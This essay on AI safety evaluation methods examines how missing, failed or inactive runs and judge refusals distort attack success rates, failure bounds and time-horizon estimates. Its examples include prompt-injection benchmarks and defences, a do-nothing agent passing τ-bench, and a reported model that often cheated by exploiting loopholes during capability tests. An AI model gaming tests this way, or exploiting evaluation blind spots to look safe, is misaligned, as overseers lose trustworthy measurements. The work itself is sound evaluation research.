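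Temkit measures the influence with Cohen's *d*, the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. Without the unreadable replies, *d* is −0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to −0.13), an average shift of about five percentage points. Temkit then recalculates *d* with every missing verdict filled in, first to shrink the effect as much as possible and then to enlarge it as much as possible. The results are −0.025, which is almost no effect, and −0.32, which is nearly twice the original. The range between them is more than three times as wide as the confidence interval.

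Seven per cent of the replies can do this because the effect is only about five points. Temkit considers both extremes implausible, since each requires every missing verdict to shift the result in the same direction. Excluding Opus also left the −0.17 unchanged. The study is better evidence that an effect exists than of its size, and at the weak extreme even the evidence that it exists is statistically marginal.

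An earlier version of the software that reads the replies recognised "no" more readily than "yes". After Temkit corrected this, *d* went from −0.14 to −0.17 on the data collected by then.

The treatment of missing results mattered least in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025). Zhang and Martinez had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with reference answers. Of the 52,500 judgments, 94.2% contained a readable verdict. They calculated each judge's total error rate by adding the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to the share of right answers it rejected. This total changed by at most 0.061 depending on whether they counted unreadable verdicts as acceptances, counted them as rejections, or excluded them.

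Whether 0.061 is small depends on the judge. On the easier half of the benchmark, with its original prompt, total error ranged from 0.094 for the best judge to 0.908 for the worst. A change of 0.061 would be about 7% of the worst judge's total error but about 65% of the best judge's.

The result also isn't a worst case, because counting every unreadable verdict as an acceptance makes the judge wrong about more of the wrong answers but right about more of the right ones, and the two changes partly cancel. Temkit's approach would count every unreadable verdict as an error. For an accurate judge with 5.8% of verdicts missing on both kinds of answer, that would add roughly 0.11 to the total, about twice the change from counting them all as acceptances. The task may also help explain the modest result, since answers to reasoning questions contain little for a content filter to block.

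### When the test finds no failures

If an evaluation finds no failures, counting missing results as passes and excluding them both give a failure rate of 0%. The two methods differ only in the upper bound they give for the true rate.

If the true failure rate is *r* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* measured cases is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is approximately 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. The rule gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1% for zero failures in 300 measured cases, and about 5% for zero failures in 60.

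Suppose the evaluator planned 300 cases but only 60 produced a verdict, none of them a failure. If the evaluator counted the missing results as passes, it would report zero failures in 300 and an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. If cases like the measured ones fail at most 5% of the time, then by the earlier formula the rate for all 300 is at most (60 × 5% + 240*q*)/300, which is 1% + 0.8*q*, where *q* is the failure rate among the missing cases. The bound is 1% only if none of the 240 missing cases would have failed. It is 5% if the missing cases also fail at most 5% of the time, and 41% if half of them would have failed.

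The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, studied agents that look up values in datasheets for electronic components. They found that a model could return the correct value without opening the datasheet, so they built a detector that checks which tools the agent used. The detector raised no alarm on 207 ordinary runs with correct answers. Treating those runs as independent gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the false-alarm rate.

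However, the 207 runs covered only 25 different values, which three models looked up repeatedly. A detector that flags nothing on one run will probably flag nothing on a near-identical one. Ye and Lin therefore calculate the bound in two other ways. It is 4.0% if each of the 74 combinations of value and model counts once, and about 11% if each value counts once. Many safety benchmarks similarly include several rewordings of one prompt or several runs of one attack.

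Their company's pilot service is an example of how coverage changes such a bound. The service has handled 126 jobs, and its detector, which uses somewhat different rules, has never raised a flag. But only 17 jobs had the necessary logging, and only 14 of those could have produced a flag. Zero flags in 14 jobs gives an upper bound of about 19% on the share of jobs that produce flags, compared with 2.4% if all 126 jobs could have produced one.

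An auditor can use the same formula to calculate how many items to examine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers about their own projects, to check that people still understand the work AI does for them. If 5% of projects would fail, 45 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 audits give a 99% chance. If only 30 of 90 planned audits took place, the chance would fall to about 79%.

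The 79% figure is calculated as if the cancelled audits were a random selection, but a team that can't explain its work has a reason to postpone its audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose putting a project on hold if its audit does not take place in time.

Zero failures in a small sample can also settle the comparison between systems A and B. Suppose the evaluator picks 11 of A's 80 missing cases at random, reruns them under conditions that prevent the original fault, and finds no failures. By the same formula, *q* is below 25% with 95% confidence, so A is probably the safer system on those 400 cases. The evaluator has to get results for all 11, because dropping any that go missing again would bring back the problem of missing results.

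### Three time horizons for one model

Tests of ability depend on the same choice. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and published the results in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve (METR, 2026). METR wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

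Sol often cheated by breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. A run with cheating has a transcript and an outcome, so it isn't missing in the usual sense. But the outcome doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so METR had to decide how to count it.

According to the trade publication R&D World, METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded the runs with cheating, and to over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, which is well beyond the range in which the test is reliable. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

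The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the choice between them also affects Sol's ranking. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus.

Discarding the disputed runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which show where a capable model begins to fail. The resulting estimate of 71 hours is therefore not a safe middle value. Its confidence interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). The interval doesn't include the 11.3 hours that METR's usual rule gives.

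Counting cheating as failure gives the shortest of the three time horizons. That is a strict way to score the model's achievement, but it is also the most reassuring figure for a reader who wants to know how dangerous the model could be.

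## When have failed or inactive runs been scored as safe?

The clearest documented cases come from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which scores technical failures as failed attacks. Bounite and Iklassov describe four ASB runs in which the model server rejected all 400 requests before they reached a model. ASB reported an attack success rate of 0% for each run.

### Rejected requests on Agent Security Bench

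The cause was a mismatch in message format. ASB opens each conversation with two system messages, which give the model general instructions before the user's text. The chat templates of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, the code that turns a list of messages into one text for the model, do not accept a second system message. Bounite and Iklassov had a corrected version of ASB's client program but mistakenly launched two runs per model without it.

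The four runs were meant to test delimiters, a defence that puts markers around the user's task and tells the agent about them. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) is about 8% for Gemma and about 20% for Qwen, so a reader of the raw results would have concluded that delimiters stop every attack. With the corrected client, delimiters lowered Qwen's ASR by 8.2 points in one pair of runs and 8.5 in the other, leaving it above 11%. Gemma's ASR rose by 1.5 and 2.6 points, and its template still rejected 56 of the 400 cases.

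Bounite and Iklassov also did four partial runs of another model, K2-Horizon-375B, through its developer's online interface. The interface returned an error on all 464 cases, and ASB again reported a 0% attack success rate. Across the eight runs, ASB recorded 2,064 failed attacks, although it never tested a model.

A researcher who sees a 0% attack success rate on 400 cases will probably open a transcript and find the error messages. The errors are harder to notice when a defence breaks only some requests. With the delimiters defence, Mistral-Nemo-12B's chat template rejected 71 cases in one run and 64 in the other, compared with 4 without the defence. ASB reported an attack success rate of 30.0% with delimiters and 30.5% without, so the defence appeared to make no difference.

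In the run with 71 rejections, the attack succeeded in 120 of the 329 cases that reached the model, or 36.5%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the undefended 30.5%, because the two cover different cases. Bounite and Iklassov therefore looked at the 320 cases that reached the model in all four runs, two with the defence and two without. On those cases, the attack success rate was 30.3% without the defence and 35.6% with it, so the defence that looked neutral may have made the agent more vulnerable.

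The outcomes of the 71 rejected cases are unknown, so the defended agent's ASR for all 400 could be anywhere from 30.0% to 47.8%. ASB reported 30.0%, the lowest possible value. The undefended agent's ASR was 30.5%, or 122 successful attacks, so three successes among the rejected cases would have given the defended agent a higher ASR than the undefended one.

A content filter caused a smaller version of the same problem. The client program crashed on 54 cases across three runs of Gemini 4 Argon, and ASB recorded each crash as a failed attack. In one run with 16 crashes, the attack success rate is 18.0% if the crashes count as failed attacks, 18.8% if they are excluded, and 22% if they all count as successes. The gap between 18.0% and 18.8% hardly matters, because 8.1% of this model's verdicts change when it is rerun under the same conditions. However, the count of technical failures may be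 too low, because some cut-off responses leave no trace in the transcript.

ASB's rule also rewards bad defences. The more requests a defence causes the server to reject, the lower the ASR, so a defence that broke every request would get a perfect score. Bounite and Iklassov include this in their threat model because developers choose how to evaluate their own defences and want them to look effective.

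### Is the defence responsible for the change?

Mistral-Nemo-12B's ASR was 5.3 points higher with delimiters in one pair of runs and 5.6 points higher in the other, but Bounite and Iklassov do not attribute this increase to the defence. Details unrelated to security, such as the order of the agent's tools, could have produced it. ASB stores the tools in a Python set, and their order depends on the hash seed, a random number that Python draws each time the program starts.

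For the psychological counsellor from the opening section, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B failed when the attacker's tool was last in the list and succeeded when it was first. Changing only the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, but the attack success rate (ASR) changed by at most 5 points because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

Sorting the tool list makes the order stable but introduces a bias. The names of ASB's attack tools begin with capital letters and those of its harmless tools do not, so ordinary sorting puts the attacker's tool first. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 48.2% with the list sorted and 29.5% with it in reverse order.

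Bounite and Iklassov's framework, TARE (Testing Attribution of Reported Effects), treats the rule for scoring failed runs as a detail that should not matter, because a claim about an agent's security doesn't mention it. TARE has five steps. The evaluator declares which details should not matter, removes their influence where possible, and measures how many verdicts the remaining details can change. The evaluator then attributes an effect to the defence only if it is larger than that remaining influence, and reports the results in a standard form.

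To test a defence, the evaluator does two runs with it and two without, each pair at two different seeds. For each pair, the evaluator calculates the share of verdicts that change between the seeds. The margin is the sum of the two shares, and the defence's effect must exceed it at both seeds to pass. For example, the sandwich defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. With it, 44 of Llama-3.1-8B's 400 verdicts changed between seeds, and without it, 59 did. The margin is therefore 103/400, or 25.8 points, so the measured drops of 4.5 and 1.8 points don't pass. For delimiters on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the margin is 9.7 points, so the increase of 5.3 to 5.6 points doesn't pass either.

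The test is deliberately strict and can reject real effects, because it allows for the possibility that every changed verdict works against the effect. Bounite and Iklassov later ran Llama-3.1-8B with and without the sandwich defence on each of eight new random tool orders. The attack success rate was lower with the defence in all eight comparisons, by 4.8 points on average (adjusted *p* = 0.016).

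The strict test covered eighteen combinations of agent and defence. Four decreases in attack success rate and one increase passed it.

### Attacks that failed because the agent stopped acting

The largest decrease came from instructional prevention, a defence that wraps the user's task in a warning. It lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's attack success rate by 26.2 and 25.1 points in two pairs of runs, against a margin of 6.2. In the first pair, 110 attacks succeeded without the defence and failed with it. In 76 of those 110 (69%), the defended agent made no tool calls. It wrote a plan at each step instead of acting, and ASB counted these cases as failed attacks.

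For this reason, Bounite and Iklassov report two other figures alongside the ASR. The *action rate* is the share of cases in which the agent makes at least one tool call, and the *ASR among acting cases* is the share of those cases in which the attack succeeds. An attack on ASB can succeed only if the agent calls the attacker's tool, so the overall ASR is the product of the two. An overall ASR of 10% could come from an agent that always acts and is successfully attacked one time in ten, or from an agent that acts in only one case in ten but is successfully attacked every time it does.

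The table shows three of the comparisons, with counts calculated from Bounite and Iklassov's percentages. Each entry gives the value without the defence, then with it.

| Agent and defence | Cases with a tool call | Successful attacks | Overall ASR | ASR among acting cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instructional prevention (390 cases) | 369 → 159 | 121 → 19 | 31.0% → 4.9% | 32.8% → 11.9% |
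| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters (400 cases) | 323 → 177 | 79 → 46 | 19.8% → 11.5% | 24.5% → 26.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters (400 cases) | 201 → 330 | 39 → 111 | 9.8% → 27.8% | 19.4% → 33.6% |

If Mistral-Nemo-12B had been stopped at random until it acted in only 159 cases, successful attacks would have fallen in proportion, from 121 to about 52. With instructional prevention they fell to 19, so random inaction can't explain the whole drop. The agent may have become better at ignoring the attacker's tool. It may also have stopped acting mostly in cases where the attack would have worked. The ASR among acting cases can't separate these explanations, because the defended agent acts in a different set of cases from the undefended one.

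On Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters did no better than the random switch. With delimiters, 46 attacks succeeded, while about 43 would have succeeded with the switch. Delimiters stopped 55 attacks, and in 32 of those cases the agent made no tool call, but about 22 attacks that had previously failed now succeeded. The drop in overall attack success rate passed the strict test, so it is unlikely to be due to the random seed, but when the agent did act, it was about as vulnerable as before.

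Qwen3-8B shows the reverse. Without a defence, its attack success rate was 9.8%, about half that of Qwen3.5-9B, but it acted in only half of the cases. With delimiters, it acted much more often, and the number of successful attacks nearly tripled. Someone comparing the two undefended models by attack success rate alone would have counted Qwen3-8B's inactivity as safety.

Inaction also makes an agent less useful. Instructional prevention lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by more than 20 points, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 50.5% to 17.0%. In the first comparison of the sandwich defence on the same model, task completion rose from 50.5% to 54.8%, and the agent made a tool call in every attack that the defence stopped. The sandwich defence changed the ASR by only about 5 points. Instructional prevention is clearly the better defence by ASR alone, but a company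 that needs a working agent might prefer the sandwich defence.

These results come from one benchmark and from open-weight models, and none of the six agents in the defence tests has more than 32 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may be less likely to stop acting. Reporting the action rate is worthwhile however common the problem is, because it only requires counting tool calls in transcripts the harness already has.

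### The airline agent that does nothing

An inactive agent can also pass a test of competence. τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy, and uses tools that read and change a database. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *Τ bench*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru. After each conversation, the grader compares the database with the state it should be in. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's replies for required text.

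Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which means the correct final database is identical to the initial one. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader marks it as successful.

*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a 2025 post, reports that a do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). The post introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC), 43 items for checking whether a benchmark measures what it claims to. One of the checklist's two main criteria, task validity, requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The do-nothing agent doesn't understand the airline's ticketing policy, so a test of that understanding should give it no credit.

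The problem is worse for τ-bench's measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts at every task scores 80% for one attempt, about 33% for five and about 17% for eight. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so it scores 38% for every *k* and would rank above the other agent when *k* is five or more.

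Seven of the ten benchmarks assessed with the checklist contained shortcuts or impossible tasks. Not all of the errors raised the agents' scores. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied partly on live websites that had since changed. Its grader looked for page elements that no longer existed and marked correct actions as wrong, which lowered the agents' measured performance by 28 percentage points.

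τ-bench's maintainers have since released two new versions. For τ²-bench in 2025, they checked the simulated customers in all domains, including the original airline and retail ones. In Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, they describe finding customers who ended conversations too early or lacked necessary constraints, and fixing them. τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with more than 75 corrections to tasks. Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, a vendor's article, quotes the maintainers' summary of these changes, which include removing wrong expected actions and fixing impossible constraints. The original repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date.

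HAL, an agent leaderboard at Princeton University, dealt with faulty tasks by leaving them out. Its *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known problems with grading or task descriptions in 24 of the 50 tasks. The other 26 form a "clean" subset. The *Benchmark* page for that subset gives examples of the problems that led to exclusion, such as wrong passenger details in the answer key and requests for flights on dates that have already passed.

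None of these accounts mentions that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. Some of the corrections may have reduced the number of such tasks by changing the expected final state. But correcting the answer key can't eliminate them all while some customers make requests the agent should refuse, because a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. A grader could distinguish refusal from inaction by also checking whether the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it couldn't help. The do-nothing agent's score on the new versions is unknown until someone tests it on them.

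### Attack texts that never arrived

An agent can also appear to resist an attack that never reached it. This happened with the harness mentioned earlier, which failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attack texts. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, a single-author audit of one benchmark, explains why. The benchmark tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a file. Each scenario had a free-text field for where the attack text belonged, and the harness inserted the text only if this field matched one of four phrases in the code. Otherwise it ran the scenario without the text, gave no warning, and still counted it as an attack.

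If an agent sees only harmless content, a correct scorer records a failed attack. However, the missing attack texts did not necessarily lower the attack success rate (ASR) in this benchmark. The scenarios shared default emails and files, and the audit describes the outcome as one crude attack text repeated dozens of times. The audit gives no figure for the effect on the ASR because nobody can rescore an attack that never took place. The benchmark's results covered far fewer attacks than its 43 scenarios suggested.

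Other defects made agents look more vulnerable than they were. The harness counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the agent did with that tool. For example, a user might ask the agent to look up a supplier in a database, while an attacker wants it to copy bank details from the same database. An agent that ignores the attacker and looks up the supplier still uses the database tool, so the harness counts a successful attack.

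The author rescored 258 recorded attack runs by also checking what the agent had asked each tool to do. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 21.7% to 1.2%, so 53 runs had been false alarms. The largest correction was for Llama 3.1 8B, whose reported ASR fell from 62.8% under the old harness to 0% under the new one. The attack texts the agent saw also changed between the two harnesses, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that drop came from the scoring error.

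Failures also made defences look worse. When a scenario required the agent to open a file that the shared environment didn't contain, the task failed, and the harness recorded this as the defence blocking a legitimate request. Even agents without any defence had a high rate of such "false rejections". This benchmark therefore had errors in both directions, and the ones that the audit could measure made the agents look less safe or their defences look more restrictive.

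The 0% for Llama 3.1 8B is more informative than ASB's 0% for rejected requests because there is evidence that the model faced the attack. It opened the content containing the attack text in 41 of the 43 scenarios and completed the legitimate part of the task in 72% of them. By the rule of three, zero successes in 41 cases are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, if the cases are independent. The attacks were fixed in advance, and a more direct text or one tailored to the model might have worked. The author is withholding the full set of attacks until final publication, so outsiders can't yet check the result.

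The audit treats a model that can't use tools differently. Running ten trivial tool-use tasks is an easy way to check whether a low ASR means anything. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten by writing ordinary text instead of valid tool calls. It would have had a low ASR under any defence, so the author reports its security as "unmeasurable rather than secure". Gemma 4 12B was thought to be unable to use tools because of its results under the old harness, but it passed all ten tasks, and the earlier failures turned out to come from the test environment.

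### Models that did not understand the request

A harmful request can reach a model intact and still fail because the model doesn't understand it. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that accept text, images, video and sound. It presented each of 972 harmful requests in 24 ways, for example as plain text, as words in a picture, or as noisy speech accompanied by a video. This gave 23,328 test cases.

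A model that can't make out the words in a noisy recording is unlikely to provide the harmful information they ask for. An ordinary ASR would count its confused reply as a failed attack. To avoid this, Pan and colleagues also ask the model a harmless question about each input, namely what it can see or hear. Five other language models compare the description with the original request and vote on whether the model understood it. Pan and colleagues then calculate a conditional attack success rate (C-ASR):

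C-ASR = (harmful responses to inputs the model understood) / (inputs the model understood)

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful recordings, understands 40, and gives harmful answers to 20 of those 40 and to none of the rest. Its ordinary ASR is 20% and its C-ASR is 50%. If a new version understood all 100 recordings and gave harmful answers to the same share of those it understood, its ordinary ASR would be 50%, so the first version's 20% would have been a poor guide to how the model behaves once it understands more recordings.

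The distinction matters when comparing simple inputs with complex ones. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, C-ASR rose from 17.6% for inputs in a single medium to 60.2% for inputs that combined text, sound and pictures or video. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 5.9% to 36.8%. If complex inputs are also harder to understand, ordinary ASR would understate this increase, because the model would fail to understand some requests it might otherwise have helped with.

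Pan and colleagues also distinguish between refusing a harmful request and failing to produce anything harmful. Their overall safety score is (1 − C-ASR)(1 + 0.5 × C-RR)/1.5, where C-RR is the share of understood requests that the model explicitly refuses. A model that never does harm (a C-ASR of 0) scores 1 if it refuses every understood request but only 0.67 if it refuses none. An evasive or irrelevant answer therefore earns some credit for safety, but less than a refusal.

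The result depends on how well the harmless question measures understanding. The five models' vote agreed with human annotators on 94.2% of 500 sampled responses. However, a cautious model might understand a disturbing image and decline to describe it. If the vote counted that refusal as a lack of understanding, the calculation would exclude a case the model would probably have handled safely, and the model's C-ASR would be too high.

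C-ASR also compares models on different sets of inputs, since each model understands different ones. A model that understands only the plainest requests might have an advantage if those are the easiest to recognise as harmful. Evaluations should therefore report the share of inputs a model understood alongside its C-ASR, just as they should report the action rate alongside the ASR among acting cases.

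### Is an inactive agent a safe one?

A reasonable objection to treating inaction as a problem is that an inactive agent can't leak data or send money to an attacker, so counting its case as a failed attack is accurate. Bounite and Iklassov accept this much, so they don't score inactive runs as inconclusive.

With instructional prevention, attackers reached their goal on Mistral-Nemo-12B in 19 cases instead of 121. This supports a claim that less harm was done in the test, even if the agent mostly stopped working. Someone who cares only about preventing those attacks has good reason to welcome the change.

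But this reduction lasts only while the agent is inactive. A company would fix the message-format error that made ASB's server reject every request, because it couldn't sell the agent otherwise. A user who asks for a booking and gets a written plan may rephrase the request or switch off the defence. Once the agent starts acting again, its overall ASR will depend on how often attacks succeed when it acts. In some jobs, such as blocking fraudulent payments or passing on a medical alarm, doing nothing causes harm.

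The objection doesn't hold when the claim is that the agent resists attacks. That claim requires that the agent received the attack, could have carried it out, and didn't. In the rejected ASB requests, the agent never received the attack, and a model that can't make tool calls couldn't have carried it out. In the cases where Qwen3.5-9B with delimiters acts, it meets both conditions, and its ASR did not improve.

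If an agent has a low ASR because it rarely acts, rather than because it resists attacks, its ASR may rise when the agent becomes more capable. When delimiters made Qwen3-8B act more often, attacks on it succeeded more often too. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, the same defence raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 0.9% to 16.2% on the 320 comparable cases, while the ASR rose by about five points. That rise in ASR did not pass the strict test, and two small models can't establish a general rule.

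A switched-off agent has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% but completes no tasks, so its ASR doesn't show that it is both secure and usable. Combining the ASR with a task score helps only if the task score gives no credit for doing nothing, and τ-bench mistakenly gives an inactive agent credit for usefulness.

The action rate also has a weakness, because it doesn't distinguish agents that resist an attack from agents that fail to act. An agent that notices the attacker's instruction in a tool description, stops, and warns the user makes no tool call, and neither does an agent that writes a plan and never carries it out. To tell them apart, evaluators have to read at least a sample of the transcripts without tool calls.

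## What happens when the judge gives no verdict?

A test case can end without a result because the judge returns no verdict, even if the agent received the attack, acted on it and left a complete transcript. The judge may refuse to grade the material because it is harmful, or a filter run by the judge's provider may block the request. The judge may also send a reply that the software can't parse, or one that is correctly formatted but empty.

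An evaluator often can't tell whether the judge refused or the filter blocked it, because they see only that the provider's service returned no grade.

### The judge that refused two questions out of six

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) presents a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese and compares it with other models on MT-Bench-PT, a set of open questions in nine categories. The judge, Anthropic's Claude, scores each answer from 1 to 10. But Claude refused to score any model's answers to two of the six questions in the safety category, regardless of their content.

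Anthropic's service returns refusals with HTTP 200, the standard code for a successful request, and marks them only in a field that gives the reason the reply stopped, so a program that checks for errors would not detect them. The averaging code skipped the two questions, so every model's safety average was based on four answers instead of six, and the original report omitted this. Menezes and colleagues searched the project's earlier results for the same marker and found it in all eight MT-Bench-PT files judged up to then.

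The averages were correct for the four scored questions, and Inspect would also have left out the other two, but the reports omitted the number of questions scored. The Manacá model averaged 9.00 for safety and a competitor, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75, a difference of three points in total over four answers. If each unscored answer could have received anything from 1 to 10, the averages over all six questions would lie between 6.3 and 9.3 for Manacá and between 6.8 and 9.8 for Tucano2-qwen, so either model could be ahead. On a separate test of 218 harmful requests, which did not depend on this judge, Manacá refused 97.2% and Tucano2-qwen refused 70.6%.

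All six models in the comparison lost the same two questions, so their averages still cover the same material. But Claude refused to judge those two questions whatever the answer was, so the questions themselves presumably set off the refusals. The four that remain are probably milder, and if so, the averages leave out the requests for which a safety score matters most.

The finding concerns one judge and two questions. Menezes and colleagues did not have the budget to test a judge from another company. They found no earlier description of this failure, but they want a fuller literature search before calling it new.

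### Blocked judgments in ten African languages

A larger trial shows how much the loss depends on the choice of judge. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a safety benchmark in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu, with an English version of every prompt. Half of the prompts are harmless questions and half requests that a model should refuse. Before the main evaluation, they tested three models as judges of other models' responses and counted the judgments that failed or that the provider blocked. They retried each blocked judgment up to three times, so temporary network faults are unlikely to explain the results.

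| Judge | Type of prompt | No verdict, English | No verdict, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Safe | 12 of 350 (3.4%) | 40 of 370 (10.8%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unsafe | 335 of 533 (62.9%) | 408 of 576 (70.8%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Safe | 0 of 823 | 0 of 823 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unsafe | 48 of 931 (5.2%) | 354 of 976 (36.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Safe | 0 of 823 | 0 of 823 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsafe | 1 of 928 (0.1%) | 1 of 928 (0.1%) |

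The highest rate of missing verdicts, about 70%, is for Claude Fable 5 on unsafe prompts in the African languages. Azime and colleagues stopped that run early to save money because it was producing so few verdicts. Language made the biggest difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where the share of unsafe prompts with no verdict was about seven times as large in the African languages as in English. For Claude Fable 5, most unsafe prompts had no verdict even in English.

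The figures pool all ten languages, so they can't show whether, for example, Wolof fares worse than Swahili. They also don't separate refusals by the judge from blocks by a filter or other failures. Azime and colleagues describe a sample of 500 per tested model. The totals in the table don't match this, possibly because they combine several models.

Losses this uneven can distort a score even if the judge's refusals have nothing to do with the quality of the responses. Of the 946 judgments that Claude Fable 5 attempted in the African languages, 61% concerned unsafe prompts, but among the 498 that produced a verdict, the share was only 34%. A hypothetical model that responds properly to 90% of safe prompts and 40% of unsafe ones would score about 60% over all 946 cases but about 73% over the judged cases, because most of the unsafe prompts received no verdict. Reporting safe and unsafe prompts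 separately would prevent this distortion, but not the one that arises if the judge also refuses the worst responses more often.

Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol for the main evaluation and had people review samples of its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. The reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of the labels, depending on the language and the type of label.

### Correct answers that the software could not read

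Software can also miss a verdict by searching for it in the wrong format. A striking measurement of this problem comes from a test with no judge, where the software had to read the tested model's answers directly.

Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, studied a small model that reads computer security log entries and names the type of threat and its severity. The scoring program looked for the label `THREAT_TYPE`, but the model wrote "Threat Type", with a space instead of an underscore. The program ignored capitalization, so it could read "Severity", but it found no threat type in any of the 50 test cases. It counted all 50 as wrong without raising an error.

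With this strict parser, the model's accuracy on threat types was 0%. With a more tolerant parser, it was 76% (38 of 50) on the same outputs. Accuracy on severity was 58% with both parsers, as one would expect if the strict parser's only problem was that it couldn't find the threat-type label.

With only fifty cases, the 95% confidence interval around 76% is wide, from roughly 63% to 86%, but well above zero. Besides accepting a different label, the tolerant parser converted detailed answers, such as a particular kind of SQL injection (an attack on a database), into broad categories before comparing them with the answer key. The mismatched label explains the 0%, but some of the 76% may depend on that conversion. Garware and Zisad warn that a parser can be too tolerant and count a wrong answer as right, but they did not measure how often theirs does so. No one had published the 0% as the system's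 accuracy. The original system's reported accuracy was 68%, and the strict parser failed on a copy that Garware and Zisad had retrained.

In this test, the lost answers made the model look useless, which gives a developer a good reason to look for a fault. If a safety judge wrote "Violation Found: yes" but the software counted only replies containing `VIOLATION_FOUND`, the same kind of mismatch would produce a reassuring violation rate of 0%.

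Parse failures are common enough among judges to matter. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had eight models judge computer-written code comments in five languages. The judges had to reply in JSON, a standard text format with named fields. Most did so reliably, but gpt-oss-20b, the smallest, gave unreadable replies to more than 20% of prompts. The unreadable replies included badly formed JSON, text that repeated until it hit the length limit, and refusals that ignored the required format. An evaluator who files all of these under "parse failure" will undercount refusals.

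A judge's reply can also be readable but not match the item under review. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, used 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school pupils. Each judge had to repeat the feedback it was assessing and label it valid or invalid. In about 9.7% of roughly 193,000 cases, the software could not assign a label because a field was missing or the judge had not accurately repeated the feedback or its line number.

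Jain and colleagues reduced the share of missing verdicts to 3.5% without asking the judges again. They accepted near-matches in the text, looked for the first line number when the judge's range did not match, and treated "incorrect" as "invalid". Evaluators can make such repairs if they have stored the judges' replies. A refusal contains no verdict to recover, so the evaluator has to get one from another judge or a person.

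### Replies with nothing in them

Some replies can be parsed but contain no judgment. Katzy and colleagues found this most often with Qwen3-VL-235B, which produced readable JSON in most settings. When they told it to reason step by step before judging, more than 60% of its replies in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch had the right structure but empty fields. A check on format alone would have passed these replies, but the judge was unusable in both settings. The material was ordinary program code, so a judge can return no verdict even when the material is harmless.

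Katzy and colleagues asked for a list of the errors in each comment, so a program that only counts the entries would record a comment as error-free when the reply is empty.

Their step-by-step format required the judge to write out its reasoning in one field before listing any errors in another. A judge that finds a comment correct should leave the error list empty but still fill in the reasoning. Software can therefore reject a completely empty reply by requiring text in the reasoning field, though this check can't establish whether the reasoning is any good.

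### How a vote counts the judges who did not answer

The problem remains with several judges, because the voting rule must still handle missing votes. Jain and colleagues first combined their 14 judges by simple majority, so feedback counted as valid if at least eight judges called it valid and as invalid otherwise. A missing vote therefore had the same effect as a vote for "invalid". If ten judges considered the feedback valid but the software lost three of their replies, only seven "valid" votes remained and the result was "invalid".

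Six models wrote the feedback. With 9.7% of the labels missing, the share of a model's feedback that the vote called valid differed from the share that human experts had called valid by up to 14.8 percentage points. After the repairs, the largest difference fell to 4.8 points, with the same judges and the same rule.

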